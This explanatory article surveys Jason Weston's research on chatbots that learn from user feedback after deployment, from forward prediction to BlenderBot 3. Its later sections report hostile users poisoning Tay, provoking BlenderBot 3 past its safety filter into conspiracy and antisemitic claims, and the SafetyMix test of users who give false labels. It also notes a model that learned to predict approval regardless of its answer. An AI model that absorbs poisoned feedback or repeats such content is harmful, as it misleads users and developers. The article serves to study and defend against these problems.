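# Jason Weston's research on chatbots that learn from their users after release

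## Why a released chatbot stops learning, and the first attempts to change that

Jason Weston is a machine-learning researcher. In late 2025, his Bluesky profile listed him as a senior director and research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and a visiting professor at New York University. His recent work concerns language models that create their own training data, the subject of his December 2025 talk, *Self-Improvement of LLMs*. From 2016 to 2023, he and a changing group of colleagues worked on a simpler version of the idea, a chatbot that improves through its conversations with people.

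### How builders made a chatbot around 2020

Chatbots were usually trained in two stages, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* for BlenderBot, the first of a series of public chatbots from Weston's group. The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge body of text to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words that came next in the text become more probable. BlenderBot was pre-trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, each a comment together with the thread above it. This makes a model fluent but also passes on some of the site's toxicity.

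The second stage is fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For BlenderBot these were mostly conversations by crowdworkers, whom researchers pay per task to chat with a model or rate its messages. Roller and colleagues chose conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy, and found that a small model with this fine-tuning could match or beat a larger one without it.

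BlenderBot's weights were fixed during deployment, the period after training in which a model talks with users. If a user told the bot that it had named the wrong director for a film, the correction became part of the text that the model read before its next reply, but the next user still got the same model. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, describe this as normal practice and identify a further problem. Conversations between people and bots can look quite different from the conversations between people in the training set, and a model can perform worse on them. The most relevant examples, conversations with the bot's own users, only start to arrive after training.

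### What users' messages offer, and what comes with them

Crowdworkers talk about what they are instructed to. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that data from crowdworkers are unlikely to match what organic users want. Organic users are members of the public who use a chatbot by choice and unpaid. The paper also argues that what these users want changes over time, while a dataset stays the same. Organic users also cost little. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) imagined a chatbot that would gather at least a hundred times as many examples after deployment as its original training set contained.

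Nobody has checked those examples, though. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had crowdworkers judge a sample of what the public wrote to BlenderBot 3. They found that 31% of the messages were of poor quality (off topic, nonsensical, rude and so on) and that 42% of those were rude or inappropriate, or about one message in eight. Some of this is carelessness, but some users set out to teach a bot bad behavior, as they did with Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 as a result. The bot itself also writes roughly half the lines in any such record, so a model that trains on the whole record trains on its own mistakes too.

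How much of the human side of a conversation is usable for training depends on the kind of conversation. When two people chat about their dogs, either could have written the other's lines. This conversation is symmetric, so a bot that takes one person's place can learn by imitating the other. A conversation in which a person tells an assistant to find a hotel in Lisbon is asymmetric, because a bot that imitated the person would learn to ask for hotels instead of finding them. The person's messages still carry information about whether the bot did well, but a builder has to extract it by other means. One option is a reward model, which is trained to predict whether people would call a message good or bad and can then score replies that nobody has rated. Weston's first attempt on the asymmetric case did not use a reward model.

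### Learning by predicting the reply

In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) set up conversations between a pupil and a teacher. The pupil reads a few sentences about where people went and answers a question such as "Where is John?", and the teacher comments on the answer. In some versions, a correct answer also earns a reward, a signal separate from the text. The obvious method is to imitate only the rewarded answers, but there are none to imitate when the teacher comments but gives no rewards.

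Weston's alternative, forward prediction, trains the network to predict what the teacher will say next. The network first reads the story and the question and gives each candidate answer $y_i$ a probability $p_i$. It then looks at the answer $a$ that the pupil actually gave and forms the sum

$$o = \sum_i p_i\,(y_i + \beta\,\mathbf{1}_{y_i = a})$$

where each $y_i$ stands for the vector that represents that answer, $\beta$ is a learned vector that marks the given one, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for that answer and zero for all others. From $o$ the network predicts the teacher's reply. The marker $\beta$ enters the sum with exactly the weight that the network itself assigned to $a$. If the network puts high probability on the bathroom and the pupil said "hallway", little of $\beta$ gets through, and a "no" is on its way. A network with its probabilities in the wrong places cannot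 tell a coming "yes" from a coming "no", so training it to predict replies pushes the probabilities toward the right answers. Afterwards the builder removes the extra layers and uses the $p_i$ to answer questions.

When the teacher gave text but no rewards, forward prediction reached 98 to 100% accuracy on the story questions, compared with 20 to 29% for imitation of rewarded answers. On a much larger set of film questions, forward prediction reached 53 to 60%, compared with 21 or 22% for imitation.

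I don't think the first of those figures shows learning from approval alone, because the teacher in that test gave the right answer after every mistake.

When the teacher said only whether an answer was right or wrong, accuracy was 93% if the pupil already got half of its answers right, 54% if it got one in ten right, and 30% if it got one in a hundred right. Accuracy also fell when the pupil kept repeating a mistake, dropping from 93% to 68% when Weston made "bathroom" half of the wrong answers. Both pupil and teacher were scripts, and the teacher had only six stock phrases for approval and six for disapproval.

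### Comments and questions from real people

Later that year, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) replaced the script with crowdworkers in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*. They trained a model on 1,000 film questions with known answers, let it answer 10,000 more, and had crowdworkers write a comment on each answer. Without comments or rewards on the new answers, the model got 33.3% of a fresh test set right. Adding forward prediction on the comments raised that to 43.1%. Rewarding every correct answer, without using the comments, raised it less, to 37.5%.

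However, the crowdworkers could see the correct answers as they wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot who wrote a film usually asks because they don't know, so they can correct it much less often.

Li and colleagues also found that forward prediction could become unstable once the model was accurate. In their simulator, they repeatedly trained a model, let it collect a new batch of replies and retrained it on those. Forward prediction alone scored 100% in the third round, 30% in the fourth, 100% in the fifth and 29% in the sixth. A model that is nearly always right receives almost only approving replies, so the easiest way to predict them is to predict approval every time, whatever the answer. Balancing the training data across the different kinds of reply kept accuracy at 97% or above in every round. Batch size mattered little, which was useful because updating a model after every message would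 require keeping all its running copies synchronized.

A bot can also ask users for information it lacks. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues hid from a model the one fact it needed to answer a question about a film. One version had to guess. The other said it did not know and asked for the answer, a crowdworker replied in their own words, and the original question came up again after some unrelated exchanges. The guessing version got 30.8% right and the asking version 79.7%. This largely tests reading, because the answer was already in the conversation and the model had to find it and connect it to the question; its weights did not need to change. A model that could ask questions during training but not during testing did worst, at 13.7%.

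Questions wear out a user's patience, so in a simulator the same team put a price on them. A correct final answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and asking cost an amount $c$ either way. It follows that asking pays only when

$$c < 2\,(q_{\text{ask}} - q_{\text{guess}})$$

where the two $q$'s are the chances of a correct answer with and without asking. If a question lifts that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, it is worth any price below 1. The trained bots behaved accordingly: they asked less as the price rose, and the well-informed ones stopped first.

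### A game with real players

All of these teachers were scripts or paid workers. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) instead collected conversations from the public through LIGHT, a free role-playing game set in a medieval fantasy world. A player and a bot each received a character and a place, such as a thief in a tavern, and talked in role for six turns each. Because both had the same task, the team could treat each player's line as the right thing to say at that point. The game automatically scored each line from one to five stars, which gave players a reason to play their roles well.

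For safety, the deployed bots picked their replies from a set of existing lines instead of composing new sentences. The team could vet these lines for offensive language beforehand, and a classifier screened messages from both the user and the bot.

By the time the team froze the data, 13,188 people had played. The team first trained the bots only on crowdworker conversations, then retrained them twice, adding about 51,000 player lines the first time and 180,000 the second. Shuster and colleagues measured hits@1/20, which is how often a model ranks the true human reply first among 20 candidates. On conversations from the game, it rose from 81.61% to 84.60% and then 87.63%. On crowdworker conversations, it barely rose, from 87.12% to 87.72%. The gain came largely from learning how players talk. Players wrote "quest" more than five times as often as the crowdworkers had and "u" 28 times as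 often, and they mentioned farms and harvests less.

The data was also cheaper. The team paid for advertisements instead of crowdworkers, and each line cost about a fifth as much. Reaching the same accuracy with crowdworker data cost over eight times more.

The game also let the team test what happens when a model learns from the bot's side of the conversation. A model trained on the players' lines reached 86.05% accuracy on the game's validation data, compared with 73.96% for one trained on the bots' lines. Careless players did far less harm, and removing the lowest-scoring conversations from the training set actually lowered accuracy slightly. That result may not hold outside the game, because its players had come to act a part, and a threat from someone playing a thief was appropriate to the role.

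It is harder to tell whether players enjoyed themselves more. Adding game data raised the share of players who started another conversation by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. Using a larger model lowered that share by 3.2 points, although the larger model contradicted itself less and stayed on topic better. Crowdworkers flagged its lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often as the smaller model's.

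### What a builder has to decide

Outside a game, developers must first decide what feedback to collect. A thumbs up takes a second to give but doesn't show what would have been better. A written correction is much more informative, but only some users can write one, and fewer will bother. The work on LIGHT adds a complication, because reducing mistakes and gaining more willing users are different goals.

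The choice of feedback signal limits the choice of training method. Imitation requires human responses worth copying, forward prediction requires user replies that vary with the quality of the chatbot's answer, and a reward model requires ratings. The early experiments could mostly ignore the question of whose feedback to trust because they paid their teachers or gave them a role to play. On an open website, a builder has to identify hostile users without excluding those who are merely terse.

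The last decision is how often to retrain. Frequent retraining keeps the data close to the current model's mistakes, but it leaves less time to inspect new data. The oscillation in Li and colleagues' model also suggests that training a good bot only on praise is risky. The BlenderBot 3 team planned to retrain in large batches, with the weights fixed in between.

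## Turning conversations into training examples: the self-feeding chatbot of 2019

Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers to comment on every answer, which people who chat for pleasure don't do. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Braden Hancock of Stanford, Weston and two colleagues at Facebook built what they called a self-feeding chatbot. It made small talk, collected its own training examples, and asked for help only when a conversation seemed to be going wrong.

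### The loop

Before deployment, the bot learned two tasks. It learned to reply by training on about 131,000 examples from PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers got to know each other. Each example consists of a stretch of conversation and the line a person wrote next. The bot learned to estimate a user's satisfaction from 1,000 ratings by crowdworkers, who chatted with an early version and scored each reply from 1 to 5. The team counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3 or higher as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the two groups distinct.

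During deployment, the bot estimates how satisfied the user is, because nobody gives ratings. It makes this estimate from the text after each user message, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the bot stores the message and the lines that led up to it as an example to imitate, then continues the conversation. If the estimate is lower, the bot asks what it should have said, stores the answer as a feedback example, thanks the user and asks for a new topic. From time to time, the builder retrains the model on everything collected so far. Raising the threshold would produce more feedback examples and fewer examples to imitate.

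### One conversation and what the bot kept

In one conversation in the paper's appendix, a crowdworker began by asking, "what's the last mistake you made?" The bot replied that it had a toothpick business. "That's not what i asked," the worker wrote. The bot apologized, repeated the worker's question and asked what it could have said in response. The worker answered, "told me about a recent mistake."

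The team removed the bot's bad reply, the complaint and the request for feedback from the stored example, according to *Self-feeding Chatbot*, the project page on ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research. The remaining context is the question about the last mistake, and the text to predict is "told me about a recent mistake". Without the toothpick exchange, the model does not train on a conversation that its own blunder derailed.

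The worker then asked what the bot did for a living. The bot said it was a psychology major and asked the worker the same question, and the worker wrote that they were studying law. The bot carried on without asking for feedback, so under the rule above, the worker's reply became an example to imitate.

The same rule could also go wrong. A little later, the worker asked how old the bot's children were, and the bot answered with a remark about air conditioning. The worker objected that this was unrelated to the question, but the bot missed the complaint and started talking about straightening its hair. When the bot misses a complaint, the complaint goes into the training set as a line to imitate. To measure the effect of such errors, the team put the complaints that the bot had caught back into the imitation examples. This lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for a model with 20,000 human-human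 examples and by 0.6 points for one with 131,000.

### Why unusable feedback still helps

Nearly half of the feedback made no sense as a reply, such as "Told me about a recent mistake". In a sample of 200 answers, 53% could have gone into the conversation word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% contained a usable line inside a suggestion ("you could say..."), 14.5% were instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", and 8% offered several options. The team did not clean any of the feedback.

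The feedback helps anyway because of how the model chooses its replies. It ranks existing lines instead of composing new ones. One network turns the conversation $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, another turns each candidate line $c$ into a vector $g(c)$, and the dot product of the two measures how well they fit. Training raises the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{c \in B}\exp\big(h(x)\cdot g(c)\big)}$$

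where $y$ is the line that the person actually wrote and $B$ contains that line and the correct lines for the other examples in the same training batch.

Given a batch of feedback, the model has to match "told me about a recent mistake" to the question about mistakes, and "talked about your college courses" to the remark about studying law. This requires $h(x)$ to capture what the user was asking for or talking about. The bot uses the same $h(x)$ to choose its replies, because the two tasks share all their weights. The feedback task extends Weston's forward prediction from scripted teachers to open-ended chat. The bot never says "told me about a recent mistake" to a user, because in conversation it picks only from the 127,712 distinct replies in PersonaChat's training set.

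Hancock and colleagues' second reason is that each feedback example comes from a point where the model failed, while the examples to imitate come from conversations it was already handling well. On average, 20,000 feedback examples helped about as much as 60,000 examples to imitate.

### What the examples were worth

The main test used PersonaChat conversations that the model had not seen and measured hits@1/20, on which random guessing scores 5%. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs.

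| Added from deployment | 20,000 human-human examples | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 to imitate | 35.4% | 37.9% | 40.2% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 feedback | 37.8% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% |

The gain is large when the builder starts with little data, from 30.3% to 39.7%. With all of PersonaChat, the gain shrinks to 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%, but is still statistically significant.

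The table also allows a rough comparison between feedback and ordinary training data. Adding 60,000 feedback examples to the smallest model brought it to 37.8%. Adding 20,000 human-human examples instead would have brought it to 36.2%, and adding 40,000 to 39.1%. Linear interpolation between those two results suggests that the feedback helped about as much as 31,000 human-human examples would have, so it took roughly two feedback examples to match one human-human example.

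That is a good rate if users answer for free, but the bot has to ask often. The team gathered its first 40,000 feedback examples in 17,250 conversations of ten turns each, so the bot asked what it should have said more than twice per conversation on average. Crowdworkers are paid to answer and may tolerate this more than ordinary users would.

Choosing from 20 candidates is also much easier than what the bot does in conversation. When the team used 10,000 candidates, the smallest model put the true human reply first 0.8% of the time without deployment examples and 2.0% with them. The largest model improved only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.8%. These scores understate how often the bot said something sensible, since many of the 10,000 lines might have been acceptable.

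Feedback was slightly more useful when the bot was retrained partway through collecting it. The team compared two models, each trained on 20,000 human-human examples and 40,000 feedback examples. For the first model, a single version of the bot collected all the feedback. For the second, the team retrained the bot halfway through, so the later feedback dealt with its remaining mistakes. The first model scored 36.7% and the second 37.1%, a small but statistically significant difference. Retraining halfway made no difference for examples to imitate (35.4% against 35.3%), which makes sense if their value does not depend on the bot's current mistakes.

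### Noticing a mistake

The loop depends on knowing when to ask. The team compared methods by their F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged cases in which the user really was dissatisfied, and recall, $R$, is the share of dissatisfied cases that the method flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The classifier trained on 1,000 ratings scored 0.84 on all three measures. With 40,000 ratings, precision rose to 0.96 and F1 to 0.90. Recall stayed at 0.84, so the classifier still missed about one in six dissatisfied users.

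An obvious alternative is to ask for help whenever the model is unsure what to say. The best version reached an F1 of only 0.56. It flagged nearly every mistake (recall 0.99), but most of the replies it flagged were good (precision 0.39). When the team required at least half of the flags to be right, it caught 4% of the mistakes. One reason is that uncertainty is often harmless in small talk. A bot may be unsure whether to say it loves seafood or finds fish gross when either reply would work equally well. The classifier's task is also easier because it uses the user's reaction to a mistake, while the uncertainty method has to predict the mistake beforehand.

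The third method used six fixed text patterns to look for phrases such as "what do you mean?" Its matches were usually correct (precision 0.91), but it caught only 27% of the cases, for an F1 of 0.42.

All of this assumes that dissatisfied users complain. The crowdworkers who tested the bot often did, but *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) found that unpaid users complain less often because they are more patient or less interested. The paper studied a chatbot that Amazon offered to owners of its Alexa devices. Of 100 randomly chosen replies, 53 contained an error and only 8 of those drew an immediate complaint, so even a perfect complaint detector would have missed the other 45.

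Weston's own group ran into the same difficulty. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) tested a satisfaction classifier on conversations in which crowdworkers had to explain what was wrong with each bad reply. Letting it read the user's next message raised its accuracy from about 75% to 95%. On public conversations with BlenderBot 3, which were not in its training data, the gain was only from 57% to 60%, where guessing scores 50%.

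Detecting dissatisfaction from a user's next message is still difficult, even with better language models. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tried to identify those answers from the users' next messages. Their measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing scores 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1, given only instructions, scored about 26%. The dataset has only 824 messages, but the users themselves labeled their dissatisfaction, which outside raters could only guess.

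Users can also be satisfied with a bad answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for doing something it should have refused.

### Why the bot could not learn from its own replies

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* reports that training the bot on its own replies made it much worse. If a satisfied user is a sign of a good reply, the bot could in principle imitate its successful replies as well as the user's lines, which would double the supply of examples and also work where the user and the bot have different roles. But adding 33,000 of the bot's replies to 20,000 human-human examples cut accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. Using only replies with an estimated satisfaction above 0.5 still cut it to 22.7%. Even with 131,000 human-human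 examples, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 39.0% without the filter and to 40.4% with it.

The bot's replies didn't fit the conversation. Clumsy wording can't explain this, because the bot chose its replies from PersonaChat, where people had written all of them. A model that trains on its own choices learns, for example, that a reply about a toothpick business is a suitable answer to a question about mistakes.

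The team then tried a stricter filter, a classifier trained on more than 34,000 examples to separate excellent replies (rated 5) from those rated 1 to 3. Even when the team let it miss nine out of ten excellent replies, at least 30% of the replies it selected were not excellent, too many to improve the model.

Their explanation starts from how users react. Complaints resemble one another because most of them express confusion or ask what the bot means, so a classifier can learn to spot them from a thousand examples. After an excellent reply, the conversation can continue in any number of ways. To recognize such a reply, a classifier has to judge whether it suits what came before, which is the task the bot is still learning.

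Researchers now call the missing condition a generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) says this gap exists, for questions with a known answer, when a method picks the right answer from several attempts more often than the model produces it in one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that work on self-improvement tends to assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Self-rewarding models, which learn from scores they give their own answers, depend on this being true. For small talk in 2019, it held for very bad replies but not for very good ones.

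### From small talk to assistants

The 2019 bot used only its own last message and the user's response to it as context, so it could not learn from a correction that depended on anything earlier.

The 2019 chatbot also picked its replies from a pool instead of writing them, and its feedback method does not carry over easily to models that write their own. Shi and colleagues trained a version of BlenderBot 2, which writes its replies, to produce users' explanations of what had gone wrong. The overlap between its words and those of good human-written replies fell from 14.7% to 12.6%. This did not exactly repeat the 2019 method, which marked feedback as a separate kind of text and kept it out of the pool of replies, but a model that writes freely can still learn to complain. They did better by having a second model use the complaint to rewrite the bad reply. Adding the rewrites to the training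 data, along with other replies that people or the classifier had judged good, raised the overlap to 16.2%.

The other restriction is that imitating users suits symmetric conversations, in which the user and the chatbot play the same role. Hancock and colleagues doubted that it would work for an assistant but expected feedback to remain useful, and later research has mostly relied on feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites the self-feeding chatbot as an early example of learning from signs of satisfaction, used 88,920 public conversations with ChatGPT. An automatic labeling method found dissatisfaction in about 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%. Because dissatisfaction was more common, *DRIFT* uses the answers that disappointed users as examples of what to avoid.

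Weston returned to learning from users' messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, about 27% of users' messages repeated or refined a request in a way that showed what had been wrong with the answer, so the bot did not have to ask for feedback. The team had a language model revise each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. This raised the model's win rate on held-out user requests by 2.5 points without filtering, and by 23.4 points when a reward model first removed poor revisions and low-quality examples. The self-feeding chatbot had learned from feedback without any cleaning, but that feedback came from paid workers answering a direct question.

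Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the revision and the reward model. They show the model the user's next message $o$ and measure how much this changes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the original answer:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ the conversation so far, $y_i$ the token in question and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. If a user asked for a yes or no and then complained about getting a full sentence, the surplus words become less likely when the complaint is included in the model's input, and training lowers their probability. The 2019 bot learned by predicting what the user would say about a mistake, whereas this method relies on a model that can already interpret the complaint. Training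 on 14,000 conversations from a curated set raised the win rate of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on a standard test of instruction following from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard mathematics and coding tasks.

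## Choosing which feedback to collect and whose to trust: the BlenderBot 3 studies of 2022

The self-feeding chatbot asked users only what it should have said. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback, from a simple good-or-bad mark to a detailed correction, all collected in the same conversations. Meta (formerly Facebook) used the results in BlenderBot 3, which it released to the public in August 2022. A companion study examined users who deliberately give bad feedback.

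### Three ways to correct a chatbot

The team first asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. Their answers produced 1,108 kinds of task, from finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau to choosing gravel for a driveway. Over about six months, more than 700 crowdworkers picked tasks from this list and tried to complete them with a bot.

The workers gave feedback on every reply. Binary feedback marked the reply as good or bad, free text explained what was wrong, and modular feedback identified the step that had failed and supplied a correction. Xu and colleagues illustrate all three with a user who asks what is happening in F1 these days. The bot searches for "F1 metric" and replies that F1 is a metric used for classification. The user marks the reply as bad, explains that the search was for the wrong type of F1, and suggests "Formula 1 news"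 as a better query. If the bot had searched well but overlooked a useful result, the user would have selected the relevant passage. For any other fault, the user would have written a better reply.

The bot also used the correction in the conversation, either searching again with the worker's query or continuing as if it had written the worker's reply. This kept weak bots from getting stuck on the first step of a task, so the team could collect feedback on later steps too. The dataset is called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk and Search).

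### From feedback to training examples

A correction is easy to learn from because it gives the right output for one step. A better query trains the bot to write queries, a selected passage trains it to find information, and a better reply trains it to answer. This works best for SeeKeR, an earlier chatbot from the same group, which writes out the relevant passage before it replies. BlenderBot 2 goes straight from the search results to the reply, so the team had it predict the passage as a separate, specially marked task. They treated free-text feedback the same way, as Hancock and colleagues had in 2019.

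Binary feedback is harder to use because it contains no correction. The team tried three methods, two of which use a reward model to rank candidate replies. In reranking, the bot writes several candidates and replies with the one ranked highest. In reward-based learning, the bot trains on the highest-ranked candidates. Both fail if none of the candidates is good.

The third method influences each word as the bot writes it. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model two outputs. The first is the usual probability that each token comes next. The second is the probability that the text would be acceptable with that token added. The model multiplies the two:

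$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(y_t = c)^{\gamma}$$

Here $x_t$ is a possible next token, $c$ is the label "acceptable", $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\gamma$ sets how much the second output counts.

Suppose a racing fan asks about F1, the bot has written "F1 is a", and the next token can only be "metric" or "sport". The first output gives "metric" a probability of 0.7 and "sport" 0.3. The second gives "metric" a 0.2 chance of being acceptable and "sport" 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.14 and 0.27, and dividing by their sum gives "sport" a probability of 66%. With $\gamma = 2$ that probability rises to 90%, and with $\gamma = 0$ it falls to 30%, which makes "metric" more likely.

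Good replies train both outputs, while bad replies train only the second. The two outputs share most of the model's weights and score every possible token at once, which makes DIRECTOR fast. In a safety test, it took 0.3 seconds per reply, compared with 2.0 seconds for FUDGE, an older method that runs a separate classifier on the most likely next tokens.

That test used toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts. An automatic classifier labeled 61% of the ordinary model's replies safe, compared with 75% with reranking and 90% with DIRECTOR. People also found DIRECTOR safer than the ordinary model, but they rated both less safe than the classifier did. In a sample of 150 prompts, they judged 54 (36%) of the ordinary model's replies safe and 107 (71%) of DIRECTOR's.

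### What each kind of feedback gained

Crowdworkers then talked with the retrained FITS bots. The table shows the share of replies that they marked as good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better final replies only | 40.3% | 52.2% |
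| Modular | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Modular and binary, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Every kind of feedback helped, and combining them helped most. The design of the bot mattered even more, since SeeKeR without any feedback did better than BlenderBot 2 with every kind.

A bot's design also affected what it could learn from a correction. Modular feedback reduced the share of replies that failed because of a bad search query, from 12.1% to 8.4% for BlenderBot 2 and from 11.9% to 8.6% for SeeKeR. Failures to use the search results properly fell from 12.5% to 10.5% for SeeKeR but rose from 18.6% to 20.8% for BlenderBot 2, perhaps because it has no separate step for choosing a passage.

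Binary feedback takes one click, and with DIRECTOR it produced about half of modular feedback's gain for BlenderBot 2 (4.6 points against 8.8) and most of it for SeeKeR (6.2 against 7.4). But the workers also rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5, and binary feedback did not improve those ratings. The average went from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR, while modular feedback raised it to 3.35 and 3.64. Avoiding bad replies may not be enough to complete a task if the bot still can't find the right information.

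Modular feedback takes much more effort to give. In the first training set, paid workers found fault with 48% of the replies and corrected each of those, making more than three corrections per conversation. Xu and colleagues expected requests for modular feedback to put off organic users, and thought free text or a quick mark might suit them better.

Even quick marks were scarce. Shuster and colleagues report that early visitors to the largest version of BlenderBot 3 liked 4% of its messages and disliked 3%. In the first FITS training set, workers marked all 38,523 bot messages. Collecting that many marks at the visitors' rate would take about 550,000 messages.

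A builder could pay a small group for corrections and ask the public only for marks. This looks promising given the combined result in the table, although the same paid workers supplied both kinds of feedback in that test.

### Two claims that need more evidence

Xu and colleagues say that a second round of feedback improved the bot further. They collected more conversations with the retrained bots and trained the best version of SeeKeR on the larger dataset. Its score for word overlap with reference replies rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar tasks and from 20.9 to 21.5 on new ones.

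No crowdworkers rated this version, and differences in word overlap this small are hard to interpret. Modular feedback alone had lowered SeeKeR's score on new tasks from 20.8 to 19.9, even though people marked more of its replies as good. The second-round training set was also larger, at 9,817 conversations instead of 5,592. To show that the second round itself helped, the team would have had to compare it with training on an equal number of extra conversations with the original bots, as the 2019 study did. That study found only a small gain.

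The other claim is that feedback on small bots greatly improves much bigger ones. Most of the feedback was on bots with around 3 billion parameters, while the largest BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion. Crowdworkers marked 64.8% of the largest model's replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, the language model that Meta fine-tuned to make it. In this test, OPT-175B had no fine-tuning and was given only a few worked examples in its input (a "few-shot" setup).

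But BlenderBot 3 had also trained on about twenty other datasets, including question answering, small talk and restaurant bookings. SeeKeR's results give an idea of how much such data can matter. It scored 49.3% before it had seen any FITS feedback, more than OPT-175B, which is about sixty times larger. A version of BlenderBot 3 trained on everything except FITS would show how much of the 21.8-point difference came from the feedback.

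### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on August 5, 2022, for adults in the United States. Visitors had to acknowledge that it could say untrue or offensive things and agree not to provoke it into doing so. The terms allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research, with identifying details removed, but visitors could keep theirs out by unticking a box.

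Visitors could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Visitors could also click on a message to see the search query and passage behind it.

A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both what the visitor wrote and what the bot was about to say. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for self-harm and medical topics such as covid. In tests without these checks, the largest BlenderBot 3 gave unsafe replies less often than the first BlenderBot to most kinds of message, but more often to messages written to provoke them (27.8% against 16.1%).

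Visitors soon got past the filter. Bloomberg News' *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that within days the bot was claiming that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election and repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories. Hearing's *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022) described a screenshot from a Wall Street Journal reporter in which the bot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich".

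Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on August 8 in a note that Meta added to the release announcement by Shuster and colleagues. She called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that researchers need public demonstrations to make chatbots robust. By then, Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate.

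That percentage probably understates the problem. Most messages got no mark, and someone trying to make a bot say something offensive has little reason to report it.

News reports compared BlenderBot 3 with Tay, but Meta planned to retrain it only in batches. Visitors could therefore provoke it, but it would not learn from them immediately. The technical report says that no retrained version should be released until its safety had been studied. The first version had been trained on the FITS corrections but did not yet use DIRECTOR, although Meta's announcement suggested that it did.

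Meyer (2022), in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, accepted Meta's case for a public test but pointed out that feedback from Americans alone could bias later versions toward the United States. Retraining on the public's messages also meant that hostile users could influence the next version.

### Finding the users who lie

Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix to test this risk. A classifier has to learn which messages are safe, using labels from users who may label them falsely. The team took messages with reliable labels, divided them among simulated users with about ten messages each, and changed some of the labels. In the main test, half of the users were honest and the other half reversed 80% of their labels, which made about 40% of all labels wrong. The team deliberately kept the training set small, at 200 messages.

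To find suspicious labels, the team split the messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this until every message had a prediction, then treated any label that disagreed with its prediction as suspect.

One filter removed every suspect message. Another removed everything from users with too many suspect labels. A combined filter removed the worst users first and then the suspect messages of everyone else. A weighted filter gave each message a score,

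$$s(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{others}}$$

and removed those that scored too low. Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose, $\bar f_{\text{others}}$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets how much the message itself counts. Take a message with $f = 0.6$, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.5. If the user's other messages average 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the filter removes the message. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the message stays.

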